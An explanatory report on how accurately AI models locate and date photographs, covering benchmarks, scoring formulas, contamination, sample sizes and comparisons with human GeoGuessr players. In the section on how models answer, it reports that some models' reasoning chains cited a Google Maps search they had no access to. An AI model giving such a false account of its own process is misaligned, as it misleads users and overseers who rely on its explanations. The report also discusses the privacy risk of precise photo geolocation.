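# How reliably AI models can tell where and when a photograph was taken

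## What it means to place and date a photograph

A vision-language model ("model" for short) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People show these models photographs and ask where the camera was (geolocation) or when the photo was taken (chronolocation). They also ask about an image's provenance, meaning its origin and history, including who took it and who first published it. Journalists, lawyers and hobbyists asked these questions long before software could answer them, and an old case shows how the questions differ.

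Frederick Cook, an American explorer, said that he reached the summit of Denali (Mount McKinley) on 16 September 1906. His proof was a photograph of his companion, Ed Barrill, holding an American flag on a point of rock. *Harper's Monthly Magazine* printed it in May 1907. The version in Cook's later book, according to Ohio State University Libraries, showed a distant peak in the lower right corner that the magazine had cropped out. Belmore Browne and Herschel Parker, who had been on the same expedition, doubted the captions. In 1910 they went back, found the rock and, according to Horrell, took their own version of the picture. The mountaineer Bradford Washburn matched the spot again in 1956. *LIFE* magazine, quoted in Georgia Tech's lecture slides *Geolocation*, put the rock 19¼ miles south-east of the mountain's south peak, at 5,400 feet.

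That settles where the camera stood, but not when. The rock looks much the same from one day to the next, so dating the picture requires other records, such as Barrill's diary. According to *Barrill's Mount McKinley Affidavit* (Washburn, 1989), a New York newspaper printed the diary in October 1909, a day after his sworn statement against Cook. Who published the picture first is a separate question, but it was useful here because comparing the two printings revealed the missing peak. Authenticity, meaning whether the image is a camera's record that nobody has altered or generated, is another question. Cook's picture does rather well on it, since Barrill did stand on a real rock with a real flag. A test for fakery alone would therefore have missed the false caption.

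First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for journalists, treats a photograph's provenance, source, date and location as separate checks. A timestamp on a social media post gives the time of upload, which may be years after the time of capture. Someone in Cairo can film an event and send the file to a friend in Paris, who posts it, so that the account, the location tag and the camera all point to different places. If one of these details is missing, the others may be useless. In the Ntaganda case at the International Criminal Court, the trial chamber could not determine the relevance of six prosecution photographs because they were undated, according to the *Photographs* chapter of the Leiden Guidelines.

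### How precise an answer has to be

Researchers usually grade a guess by its distance from the true location. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) uses five radii that are common in the field: 1 km for street level, 25 km for city, 200 km for region, 750 km for country and 2,500 km for continent. The names are approximate, since a guess within 750 km of the truth can still be in the wrong country. Paris and Lyon are 380 km apart, so "Paris" for a street in Lyon counts as right at country level and wrong at region level. The camera position, the spot where the photographer stood, is more precise than any of these levels.

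Cook's rock is nineteen and a quarter miles (about 31 km) from the summit of Denali. A model that placed his picture on the summit would be right at continent, country and region level and would miss the city-level threshold by 6 km, yet its answer would support Cook's false claim. A coarse answer can refute a claim, as when a photograph captioned as Syria shows a street in Brazil, but it cannot confirm a more precise one.

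Time can also be given at different levels, such as the decade, season, day or hour, but these do not nest as places do. A street identifies its city and country, whereas a shadow can indicate the hour even when the year is unknown. Working out the hour usually depends on knowing the place as well. SunCalc, a web tool that First Draft recommends, gives the angle of the sun for a chosen day and location, so it mostly helps someone who already has the location.

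How precise a location or date must be depends on its use. For a geography lesson or a round of GeoGuessr, the online game in which players locate Street View images, the right country is already a decent result. A newsroom checking a picture of an explosion generally needs the city and the day, and often the street. The last kilometre matters most for privacy, because a stalker can do far more with the name of a road than with the name of a large city. A court needs a date that falls within the period of the charges, and it also needs to see how investigators reached their answer. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a manual for such cases from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), asks investigators to keep records that let them explain the steps they took and the steps they left out. Coordinates from a model with no supporting record do not meet that standard,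 even when they are correct.

### The evidence

A digital camera stores metadata in the image file, including the date, the time, the camera settings and, if GPS is on, the coordinates. If this metadata survives, it can give both the place and the time more exactly than the picture itself can. It seldom survives, because almost all social media platforms remove it on upload, and an investigator then has to ask the photographer for the original file. People can also edit it. According to First Draft's guide, last updated in 2019, only the most sophisticated fraudsters were likely to try this, but that looks optimistic given how much free software can edit these fields.

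Visible clues are anything in the picture itself, such as writing, licence plates, area codes on billboards, plants, road markings, weather and clothes. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which are most useful. For the paper, three top GeoGuessr players wrote 800 explanations of how they located street scenes. They mentioned infrastructure such as utility poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. They mentioned local culture least, though a layman might look for it first.

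Reverse image search takes an image as the query and returns copies of it or similar images. It is the main tool for establishing provenance, and it also helps date a photograph, because the oldest copy it finds sets the latest possible date. A picture that was online in 2015 does not show an event from 2026. Finding no copies is much weaker evidence, because the photograph may be new or the search engine may never have indexed the page that carries it.

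Unlike the rest, comparison with maps, satellite images and street-level imagery tests a candidate location, which has to come from another source. The investigator takes several features, such as a road junction, a mast on a hill and an oddly shaped roof, and looks for the one spot from which they all line up. The usual obstacle is old imagery, because war or a hurricane can change a landscape before the satellite archive is updated.

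A model that receives only a photograph's pixels must rely on visible clues. An earlier verification guide by First Draft (2017) grades how firmly someone has established a photograph's location. Signage, architecture and clothing are enough for "a broad geographical region", but confirmed coordinates require checking the landscape against mapping tools. Under this guide, an unaided model's answer ranks low even if it gives precise coordinates.

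### How a model produces an answer

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts them into long lists of numbers, called features. A language model then uses those features and the words of the question to generate an answer piece by piece. The model does not look anything up during this process, so if the answer depends on knowing that a type of signpost is found in Spain, that knowledge must already have been stored in the model's parameters during training.

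Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much information about location is present in the features of models not trained specifically for geolocation. They fitted a simple linear formula to the features from each layer to predict latitude and longitude. In models trained on images and text together, the formula accounted for up to 80% of the variation in the coordinates of landmarks and street scenes. In models trained on images alone, the average was mostly below 30%, and a billion-parameter model of that kind did worse than a much smaller one trained on images with captions. The figures were lowest for close-ups of objects and pictures of food. When the researchers added a request for coordinates, the figure for landmarks rose as high as 88% in one model. In another, the location signal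 faded in the later layers without such a request. The results suggest that much of this geographic information comes from text, though they do not prove that a model relies on the same features when it answers.

Some models answer at once, and others first write a reasoning chain, a series of steps presented as leading to the answer. Writing the steps can help, as in *Mission* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), where a step-by-step framework improved on the plain models and reached 28.7% accuracy at the 1 km threshold. But the steps may not show how a model reached its answer. James Hays of Georgia Tech, who has worked on geolocation for almost twenty years, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he believes models are "implicitly recognizing" the place and then "hunting for evidence" to support it. In his group's GeoRC study, some chains cited a search on Google Maps, although the models had no access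 to any tool.

Some products give the model tools, most often web search, so it can turn a half-legible shop name into a query, read the results and revise its guess. Its final answer may then depend more on a web page about the photograph than on the photograph itself. That is fine for an editor who wants the location, but misleading for anyone judging how well the model reads images. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark with 310 street-level tasks and optional web search, found that neither searching nor reasoning guaranteed better results when visual clues were few.

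A model can also answer correctly by remembering the photograph, if its training data included the image with a caption that named the place. Such an answer predicts little about how well the model will do on new photographs. *Pinpoint* (2026) warns that two standard test sets of Flickr photographs, public since 2017, are probably in the training data of many current models.

Or the model may know the place without having seen the image. This is harder, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *AcrossPlace* by training a model to pick the street image that fits a written description. When the candidates included the image the description was based on, the model's first choice was right 19.69% of the time. When they replaced it with a different image of each place, usually facing almost the same direction but typically taken about four years apart, the figure fell to 12.31%, so part of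 the model's apparent knowledge of a place was knowledge of one picture of it.

A model may also know neither and work from general clues. Radu Casapu, a GeoGuessr world champion, described to Georgia Tech how he does this without needing to have seen the road before. A red hipped roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal, what looked like eucalyptus narrowed that to northern Portugal or Galicia, and flat, wide signposts indicated the Spanish side of the border. This kind of inference tends to identify a region rather than an address. In a Street View test where 92% of the locations had no training photograph within 100 metres, PIGEOTTO, a model related to the PIGEON system, placed 65.7% of its guesses within 750 km of the correct location and 0.7% within 1 km.

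The user sees the same confident place name in each case. But a photograph taken yesterday is too recent to be in a model's training data, so any match the model makes without web search is with a different picture.

### From Im2GPS to general models

Specialised systems came first. Im2GPS, which Hays and Alexei Efros published in 2008, compared a photograph with 6 million geotagged Flickr pictures and estimated the location from the closest matches, so it needed a similar picture in the database. Google's PlaNet (2016) divided the Earth into cells and trained a neural network to choose among them, because networks did poorly at predicting coordinates directly. GeoCLIP (2023) went back to retrieval, but matched photographs to GPS coordinates instead of other photographs. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and trained a second encoder to align coordinates with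 CLIP's image features. PIGEON, from the same year, combined cells with retrieval. It used cells that follow administrative borders, gave partial credit for nearby cells during training, and then searched among clusters of training images inside the most likely cells. Using four views that covered the full circle around the camera, it placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km and won all six games against one of the world's best GeoGuessr players. Most people with a photograph have only one view, and in a cut-down version of the system, going from four views to one raised the median error from about 61 km to 131 km.

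Most testing now uses general models. Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat said in April 2025 that they had "improved dramatically" at both geolocating and chronolocating since his group's 2023 tests, though he added that someone still has to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Newer benchmarks such as Epoch AI's *GeoBench* test general models directly on the GeoGuessr task. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that specialised systems had benefited from being trained and tested on pictures by the same photographers. On a large street-view benchmark, 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the training set. With those photographers removed from the training data, the leading specialised system fell from 73.62% to 46.92% of countries correct. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, which does not use that training set, stayed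 at 66.42% and moved from fourth place to first, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol second. Outsiders cannot check Google's and OpenAI's own training data in the same way.

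## Scoring an answer and judging a test

Most accuracy figures for geolocation start from the distance error, the distance over the Earth's surface between the predicted location and the true one. Researchers usually calculate it with the haversine formula, which treats the Earth as a sphere of radius r = 6,371 km. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂,

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

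The Earth is slightly flattened. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models explore Street View, reports that this changes the distance by less than 0.6%. This hardly matters compared with models' errors.

### Mean, median and thresholds

A test produces one error per photograph, and the tester then has to reduce them to a few numbers. The mean is the sum of the errors divided by their count. The median is the middle error once they are in order. Suppose that two models each locate five photographs, with these invented errors:

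- Model A: 0.6, 12, 40, 70 and 9,000 km
- Model B: 150, 220, 300, 350 and 480 km

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 40 km | 300 km |
| Mean error | 1,825 km | 300 km |
| Within 1 km | 20% | 0% |
| Within 25 km | 40% | 0% |
| Within 200 km | 80% | 20% |
| Within 750 km | 80% | 100% |
| Within 2,500 km | 80% | 100% |

Model A has the better median and Model B has the better mean, because a single guess on the wrong continent accounts for nearly all of A's total error. The mean and median can also favour different systems in real tests. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a geolocation system that differed in how finely they represented position. One version had a mean error of 825 km and a median of 117 km, while another had a worse mean, 979 km, but a better median, 83 km.

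Which model is better depends on how the answer will be used. A is better for an analyst who will check every suggestion against satellite images, because it gives a useful lead four times out of five. B is safer for someone who sorts thousands of pictures by continent without checking them.

Readers also need to check which average is reported. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, gives the best model's error as 892.54 km, labelled a median in the text and a mean in the results table. The same table lists a mean longitude error of 4,379 degrees for one weak model, although no two points on Earth are more than 180 degrees of longitude apart. Some of that model's answers must have been invalid coordinates, and a few such answers can dominate a mean.

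The shares of answers within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km of the true location avoid this problem, since misses of 3,000 km and 15,000 km count the same. However, at the 25 km threshold, an error of 24 km counts as a success and one of 26 km as a failure. Labels such as "city level" can also mislead, because they refer to a distance threshold in some tests and to matching place names in others. Wei and colleagues used both measures to score one system on one set of street-level images. It placed 33% of the images within 25 km of the true location but named the right city for only 25%. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, report up to 66% "exact position" accuracy, but they count an answer as exact if it gives the right city.

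### The GeoGuessr score

Many tests convert each error into points, as the online game does. GeoGuessr does not publish its rule, but players and researchers have worked it out from the game's results:

S = 5000 · exp(−10d/D)

Here d is the distance error and D is the diagonal of the smallest latitude–longitude rectangle that contains the map being played. For the world map, D is 14,916.862 km, so the score halves with every 1,034 km of error. A map of one country has a smaller D, so the same error lowers the score more.

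This score has two advantages over mean distance. It is bounded, which limits how much one very wrong guess can change the average, and zero is a natural score for an answer that contains no location. However, it barely distinguishes between small errors. An error of 500 m scores 4,998 points and an error of 5 km scores 4,983, a difference of 0.3% of the maximum. For an investigator, that may be the difference between searching a few streets and searching a whole town.

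*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, a Bellingcat test by Postma and Ramalho (2026), added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100. Each tenfold reduction in error adds the same number of points, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 m. A simple version, invented here for illustration, is L = 80 − 20 · log₁₀(d), where d is the error in kilometres and the result is held between 0 and 100. It gives full marks for an error of 100 m or less and takes off 20 points for each tenfold increase beyond that.

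| Distance error | GeoGuessr score (of 5,000) | Invented logarithmic score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 | 86 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 66 |
| 200 km | 4,373 | 34 |
| 2,000 km | 1,308 | 14 |

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Model B beats Model A on the average GeoGuessr score, 4,101 to 3,922, although none of Model B's guesses came within 100 km of the true location. On the logarithmic score, Model A wins, 47 to 31. However, a logarithmic score gives little weight to the difference between the wrong region and the wrong continent. Postma and Ramalho report both scores.

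Some papers convert an average score back into kilometres. Mao and colleagues do this, but warn that the result is not the mean error. For Model A it would be 362 km, which is far from the mean, the median and each of the model's five errors.

### Scoring a date or an hour

Dating errors can be measured in years, so testers can report their mean or median, as they do for distance. A guess of 1968 for a photograph taken in 1972, for example, is off by four years. Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025), in *A Matter of Time*, tested 37 models on dating more than 10,000 images to a year.

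Hours and months go round in a circle. If a model answers 23:30 for a photograph from 00:30, plain subtraction gives an error of 23 hours when the times of day are one hour apart. Shatwell, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *GT-Loc*, correct this by taking the shorter way round. With Δ as the difference in fractions of a full cycle, the error is

min(|Δ|, 1 − |Δ|)

The error is the smaller of |Δ| and 24 − |Δ| in hours, or of |Δ| and 12 − |Δ| in months, where Δ is the difference between the predicted and true values. The largest possible error is therefore 12 hours or six months. If photographs were spread evenly over the day, random guesses would be off by six hours on average, so a mean error of four hours is less impressive than it sounds. But most people take photographs in daylight, so a model could get its average error below six hours by answering "early afternoon" every time.

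A test can mark an answer right or wrong by whether its error falls within a set limit. TimeSpot counts a time as correct if it is within one hour of the truth, and also reports the mean error. If the photographs were spread evenly over 24 hours, blind guessing would be correct about 8% of the time.

For seasons, months and phases of daylight, TimeSpot requires the exact category. This makes scoring simple, but near misses get no credit, so "January" for a photograph from 31 December is as wrong as "July". The season also depends on the hemisphere, so a model can recognise the month but get the season wrong by putting the photograph on the wrong side of the equator. The score from always giving the same answer is a useful baseline for any category. In TimeSpot, 584 of the 1,455 photographs were taken in the afternoon, so answering "afternoon" every time would be right 40% of the time. Of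 the 27 models in the main results, 15 did worse.

### How a test can mislead

Contamination, the presence of test images or their answers in a model's training data, inflates scores, even if the training data doesn't include the identical picture. Wei and colleagues measured how far each test location was from the nearest training location. For two standard sets of Flickr photographs, between 87% and 97% of test locations had a training location within 1 km, compared with 0.1% for OpenStreetView-5M, a street-level collection designed to keep training and test locations apart. Up to 42% of their own system's guesses were within 1 km of the true location on one of the Flickr sets, but fewer than 0.3% were on OpenStreetView-5M. Some of that gap must come from the pictures themselves, since a tourist's snapshot of a famous square is easier to place than a country road, but the Flickr figure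 alone would still badly mislead a reader about the system's accuracy.

Outsiders cannot make this count for a commercial model, so the best remedy is to use photographs that have never been online, as both Di Gisi and colleagues and the Bellingcat testers did. The photographs stop being suitable once their owners publish them. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, an investigative journalism network's reprint of an earlier Bellingcat test, mentions five photographs that the testers dropped because their previous article had printed them.

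The choice of images affects a system's score even without contamination. IM2GPS, one of the oldest test sets, has 237 pictures, and Haas and colleagues describe it as landmark-only. Their system PIGEOTTO had a median error of 70.5 km on it, against 383 km on a broader set of Flickr photographs. The mix of locations also affects the score. By Wei and colleagues' count, 77% of the locations in the broader set are in North America or Europe and 1.7% are in Africa, so a system's overall score on it is almost no guide to how accurately it would place a photograph from Chad.

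A model may also decline to answer (abstention), and the tester has to decide how to score that. Mao and colleagues give it zero points. In 42 rounds from GeoGuessr championships, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 4,401 points in the five it answered but 524 overall, because it abstained in the other 37. Neither average describes the model fairly, because abstentions count as the worst possible guess in the overall average, and the higher average covers only five rounds, which the model in effect selected. Under zero scoring, a model never gains by abstaining, since even "New York" for a photograph of New Delhi scores 2 points. In a newsroom, false coordinates can do more harm than none. A good report gives the share of photographs the model answered next to its accuracy on those.

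Other tests force an answer. Postma and Ramalho asked for one set of coordinates per photograph, and one of Di Gisi and colleagues' prompts allowed only a place name. This makes models easy to compare, but a model that can narrow a photograph down only to "a harbour somewhere in the Mediterranean" must name a specific harbour, and the score doesn't show whether it could tell a sound answer from a guess. Giving two candidates usually counts as a failure too. Under Mao and colleagues' matching rule, "Kenya or Uganda" is wrong even if the answer is Kenya. The rule is reasonable, because otherwise a model could raise its score by listing many countries, but an investigator would find the two names useful.

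Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same photograph can produce different answers on different runs. Wei and colleagues tested a system that adapts an image generator's method to produce locations. For a photograph of a forest track in Québec, one of three runs chose the wrong continent, where the forest looks similar. When they ran the system 16 times per image and took a point from the largest cluster of answers, the share of answers within 200 km of the true location rose from 58% to about 62% on one test set. A test with one run per image cannot show whether a model is reliably right or was lucky that time. However, running a model five times on each of 52 photographs still gives a sample of only 52 photographs.

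### How much a small sample can show

Several models in the Bellingcat test placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within 1 km. Ten out of 52 is 19%, but another 52 photographs of the same kind would probably give a different number. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for the underlying rate. With p as the observed share, n as the number of photographs and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

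( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For p = 10/52 and n = 52, the centre is 21.3% and the margin is 10.6 points, so the interval for the model's true rate on such photographs runs from about 11% to 32%.

If a rival model placed 15 of the 52 within 1 km, or 29%, its interval would be 18% to 42%, which overlaps widely with the first model's. Because both models were tested on the same photographs, counting only those where one succeeded and the other failed gives a sharper comparison. If the rival alone succeeded on seven and the first model alone on two, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. A ranking based on 52 photographs can identify a very weak model, but it cannot put the best models in order.

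At this rate, a test needs about 660 photographs to bring the margin down to three points. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* chart uses 6,000, for a margin of about one point, but they come from a public Flickr collection, so models may have been trained on some of them. The chart's lines for human players come from Haas and colleagues, who measured them in GeoGuessr matches, not on these photographs.

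Di Gisi and colleagues describe a set of 100 photographs, which could produce any whole percentage. But almost every percentage in their results is a multiple of 1/41 after rounding. For example, 66% is 27 out of 41, and 93% is 38 out of 41. This suggests the scores are based on 41 photographs, in which case the interval around the top result of 66% is 51% to 78%. All of these intervals account only for random variation in which photographs were chosen, not for bias in the choice.

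### Questions to ask of an accuracy figure

- What counted as correct: a radius in kilometres, a matching place name, or a window of time? Is that as precise as the job requires?
- If the figure is an average, is it a mean, a median or a score converted back into kilometres?
- Had the photographs, or others from the same spots, been online before the model's training ended?
- Who chose the photographs, and do they look like the one in question? A result on city landmarks is poor evidence about a field.
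- How many photographs did the model leave unanswered, and did the tester drop them or score them as zero?
- Could the model say that it did not know?
- How many different photographs were there, how many runs did each get, and how wide is the interval?
- What would the same answer every time have scored?
- If the report compares the model with people, did they have the same images, the same time and the same tools?

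## Placing a single photograph without tools

The fullest recent test of models on ordinary photographs is in Anthropic's study of military and surveillance uses, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included the task because a photograph can show where a person of interest has been. The study reported how well five models placed 6,000 pictures without metadata or tools such as reverse image search.

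The pictures came from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs. Anthropic used only those with permissive licences and precise geotags, and spread the sample across the continents. It removed images that nobody could place, such as vector art and extreme close-ups. Four of the models are Anthropic's own. The fifth, Kimi K3, is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot.

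| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Even with the best model, half of the answers were more than 37 km off, and about three in four were more than 1 km off. Mythos Preview's median error was a fifth of Opus 5's, but its share of answers within 1 km was less than six percentage points higher, so much of the gain came from finding the right city or region. Anthropic credits better vision and knowledge of the world, and gives the example of a pub in Cape Town that Mythos 5 placed correctly while two weaker models were misled by a better-known namesake in New Zealand.

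Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error. But Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km of where they were taken, so it is the better source of leads.

Anthropic ran a second test on photographs from after the models' training cut-off, in case the first set was in their training data, and reports "a similar distribution of results". This is the right check, but Anthropic gives no median or sample size for it, so a reader can't tell whether the 37 km median became 40 km or 70 km. The second test rules out memorization of the test photographs, but the models may still have learned from other pictures of the same places.

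Other companies' models do about as well on similar material. In November 2026 Jiang and colleagues tested two of them on YFCC4k, a set of 4,536 Flickr photographs. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash got 24.3% of its answers within 1 km, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol got 17.2%. The set is weighted heavily towards Europe and North America, so these results don't show that Gemini is as accurate as Mythos Preview. Both models did better than PIGEOTTO, the specialised system that Haas and colleagues built in 2023, which reached 10.4% on the same photographs despite the advantage of having been trained on other pictures by many of the same photographers.

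### The comparison with people

Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It had no human results for its own photographs, so it used results from GeoGuessr, where Haas and colleagues had entered PIGEON, their Street View system, in 458 matches against human players. The players' median error was 151 km in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division.

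The players and the models did not face the same task. Some of the differences made the players' task easier, and others made it harder. The players could turn around and move along the road, whereas the models had one still frame. PIGEON's median error more than doubled when a version of it had one view instead of four. But GeoGuessr makes the rounds harder as a match goes on. PIGEON's error was higher in those matches than the 44 km it had on a random sample of Street View locations, and the same must apply to the people it played. The subjects of the photographs also differed, because Street View cars photograph whatever is beside the road, while people on Flickr tend to photograph things they think are worth a picture.

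Haas and colleagues tested PIGEOTTO on both Flickr photographs and Street View scenes, which gives a rough idea of how much the type of image matters. Its median error was 383 km on the Flickr photographs of YFCC4k and 415 km on the Street View scenes, so by that measure the two were about equally hard. But it placed 10.4% of the Flickr photographs within 1 km, compared with 0.7% of the street scenes. PIGEOTTO's training must account for part of this difference, since it included Flickr pictures but no Street View, whereas human players practise on Street View rather than Flickr pictures.

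We can conclude very little about Opus 5 from this comparison. Its 181 km is "roughly level" with the Master Division's 174 km only if all these differences cancel out. Mythos Preview's fourfold lead over the champions is harder to attribute to the differences, and a strong player limited to one still frame would probably lose to it. Testing top players on a few hundred of the same photographs under the same conditions would settle how they compare with the models.

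PIGEON was already beating champions in 2023, so beating people at this is also less new than the word "superhuman" suggests. A general model can now do it with ordinary photographs. But the people were playing a game from memory, and a model that beats them might not beat an investigator with maps, a search engine and an afternoon to spare.

Some human baselines are much weaker. For the Street View benchmark in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (February 2025), Jay, Nguyen and colleagues recruited eight volunteers, themselves included, with little or no experience of GeoGuessr. These volunteers are a fair stand-in for the general public, but outscoring them does not show that a model can outscore an expert. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, named the right country for 85% of the images and the right city for 14%.

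### What makes a photograph easy or hard

A model's score depends at least as much on the photographs as on the model. Two studies show this well because both tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on four sets of images. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a new benchmark, IMAGEO-Bench. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those tested, so the table is useful for comparing its rows, not for judging current accuracy.

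| Photographs | GPT-4.1's result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Resembling social media posts | 61% within 1 km | Grainge and colleagues |
| Flickr, small set (IM2GPS) | 23.2% within 1 km | Grainge and colleagues |
| Flickr, larger set (IM2GPS3k) | 19.1% within 1 km | Grainge and colleagues |
| Street-level scenes from 225 countries and territories | 11.6% within 100 km | Grainge and colleagues |
| City streets with visible clues | Median error 10.5 km | Li and colleagues |
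| Shops, parks, hotels and other US places | Median error 236 km | Li and colleagues |

GPT-4.1's results in the two rows of street scenes differ so much because the pictures were selected differently. Both sets consist largely of pictures from Mapillary, a site where volunteers upload street-level images. Li and colleagues started from a collection that covers 688 cities, kept only pictures of good quality, and then removed by hand those without signs or other clear clues. On that set, GPT-4.1 got within about 10 km half the time. Grainge and colleagues drew 500 images from OpenStreetView-5M, which is mostly rural, and left the hard ones in. On those, it got within 100 km only about one time in nine. The usual summary of their study, that models are weak on street scenes, would be more accurate if it specified roads with no writing beside them.

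Visible text probably also explains much of the 61%. About 85% of the images that resemble social media posts contain some text, and a model that can read a restaurant's name may need little else to locate the photo. Grainge and colleagues conclude that models are better at "identifying people-centric environments" than places in general, and they see this as a threat to privacy. The threat is real, but they do not report results separately for images with and without text, so it is unclear whether the models do well because they recognize social scenes or because they can read signs.

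The 61% is also less precise than it looks. Grainge and colleagues describe a set of 1,000 images, but all 25 models have whole-number percentages on it, which would be very unlikely unless the scores were based on 100 images. If so, the 95% interval runs from 51% to 70%, and GPT-4.1 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 60%, by one photograph.

Refusals affected the ranking too. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average accuracy of all 25 models at naming cities (41%) and countries (78%), but placed only 37% of the social-media-like images within 1 km of their true location. On average, it gave no usable coordinates for a third of the images. The smaller o4-mini gave none for 61%, largely because it replied that it could not help. A low score at 1 km in this study may therefore reflect a company's privacy policy more than its model's ability to locate photographs.

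In IMAGEO-Bench, every model did worse on the US places than on the city streets. Many of the photographs of US places are customers' snapshots from Google Maps, often taken indoors, and a hotel room in Ohio looks much like one in Oregon. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the ten models at naming cities, had a median error of 4.2 km on the streets and 150 km on the US places. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to find which features were associated with naming the correct city. Urban and outdoor scenes and the presence of a landmark raised the odds for nearly all models, while rural, natural and indoor scenes lowered them.

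The landmark result needs some care because each model decided for itself whether a picture contained a landmark. A model is more likely to call a building a landmark if it has recognised it, so the label may be a result of recognition rather than its cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of the images, compared with 41.77% for the other models, and its labels did not help predict whether its answers were correct.

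A more recent study, published by Di Gisi and colleagues in April 2026, used private photographs that had never been online, so the models could not have seen them before. The pictures came from 13 European countries and Mexico. Gemini 3 Pro named the right town or place for 66% of them, came within 50 km for 78% and named the right country for 93%. For Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, the figures were 27%, 39% and 71%. The scores appear to rest on only 41 photographs, but the gap between the two models is too large to be explained by the small sample. A good model can therefore place an ordinary holiday picture it has never seen, at least in Europe. Google has since released newer models, including the one that Jiang and colleagues tested, and these would probably score higher on similar photographs.

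Some of those pictures had no writing or buildings. One showed a shallow green lagoon with a sandbar and a seabird on some old wooden posts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it on Isla Holbox in Mexico. One of its explanations included a remark that people often photograph those posts. It seems that a natural scene can be easy to place if enough visitors have photographed it.

Di Gisi and colleagues also tried asking the models for written reasoning before the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's score for exact places fell from 66% to 63%, probably a difference of one photograph. The country score of the small Gemma 3 model fell much more, from 76% to 49%.

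### Rural scenes and neighbouring countries

Wrong answers have a geography of their own. Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, asked nine open models to name the country for about 168,000 images from three sources. The models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading commercial ones. But the study, from April 2026, breaks down their errors in unusual detail. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, the best of the nine on two of the three sets:

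| | GeoGuessr screenshots | Frames from YouTube city videos | Mapillary street images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct country, all images | 74.8% | 65.8% | 45.5% |
| Correct country, urban | 83.8% | 68.8% | 51.3% |
| Correct country, rural | 68.5% | 41.5% | 44.8% |
| Errors that named an adjacent country | 42.4% | 42.9% | 29.8% |
| Errors three or more borders away | 47.8% | 45.5% | 57.8% |

The gap between urban and rural scenes ranges from about 6 to 27 points. Three models, including Qwen3-VL-4B itself, each sorted the images into urban and rural, and the table gives the averages. The results varied most between the three sortings for rural YouTube frames and urban Mapillary images, so those two figures are the least reliable. All nine models did better on urban scenes in all three sets, though one did so by only half a point on the Mapillary images. Shop signs, number plates and street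 furniture reveal more about a location than crops and fences do.

Neighbouring countries account for a large share of the errors. On the GeoGuessr screenshots, Qwen3-VL-4B put about 11% of all images in a country next to the right one. These mistakes are plausible because vegetation, building styles and sometimes languages continue across borders. But it put another 12% at least three borders away, so reading its "Thailand" as "Thailand or a neighbouring country" would still leave many errors. Weaker models' guesses were further off. For one version of LLaVA, an older open model, 90.5% of the errors on the same images were three or more borders away.

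Distance alone doesn't show whether a mistake was reasonable, because some neighbouring countries look quite different and some distant ones, such as Portugal and Brazil in the study's example, look alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore took each wrongly placed image, found the five other images in the set that most resembled it, and checked whether any came from the country the model had named. When Qwen3-VL-4B placed a Malaysian street in Singapore, all five of the most similar images were from Singapore, but when it placed another Malaysian scene in Brazil, none of the five were Brazilian. On the GeoGuessr screenshots, at least one of the five images came from the named country in 44% of the model's errors.

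Climate also affects accuracy, but how hard a landscape is to place depends on how many countries in the test share it. On the Mapillary images, the best score was 76.8% for boreal scenes (northern forest) and 20.5% for tropical scenes. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that only a few countries have boreal forest, while dozens of similar-looking countries lie in the tropics. On the GeoGuessr screenshots, however, boreal scenes were among the harder ones.

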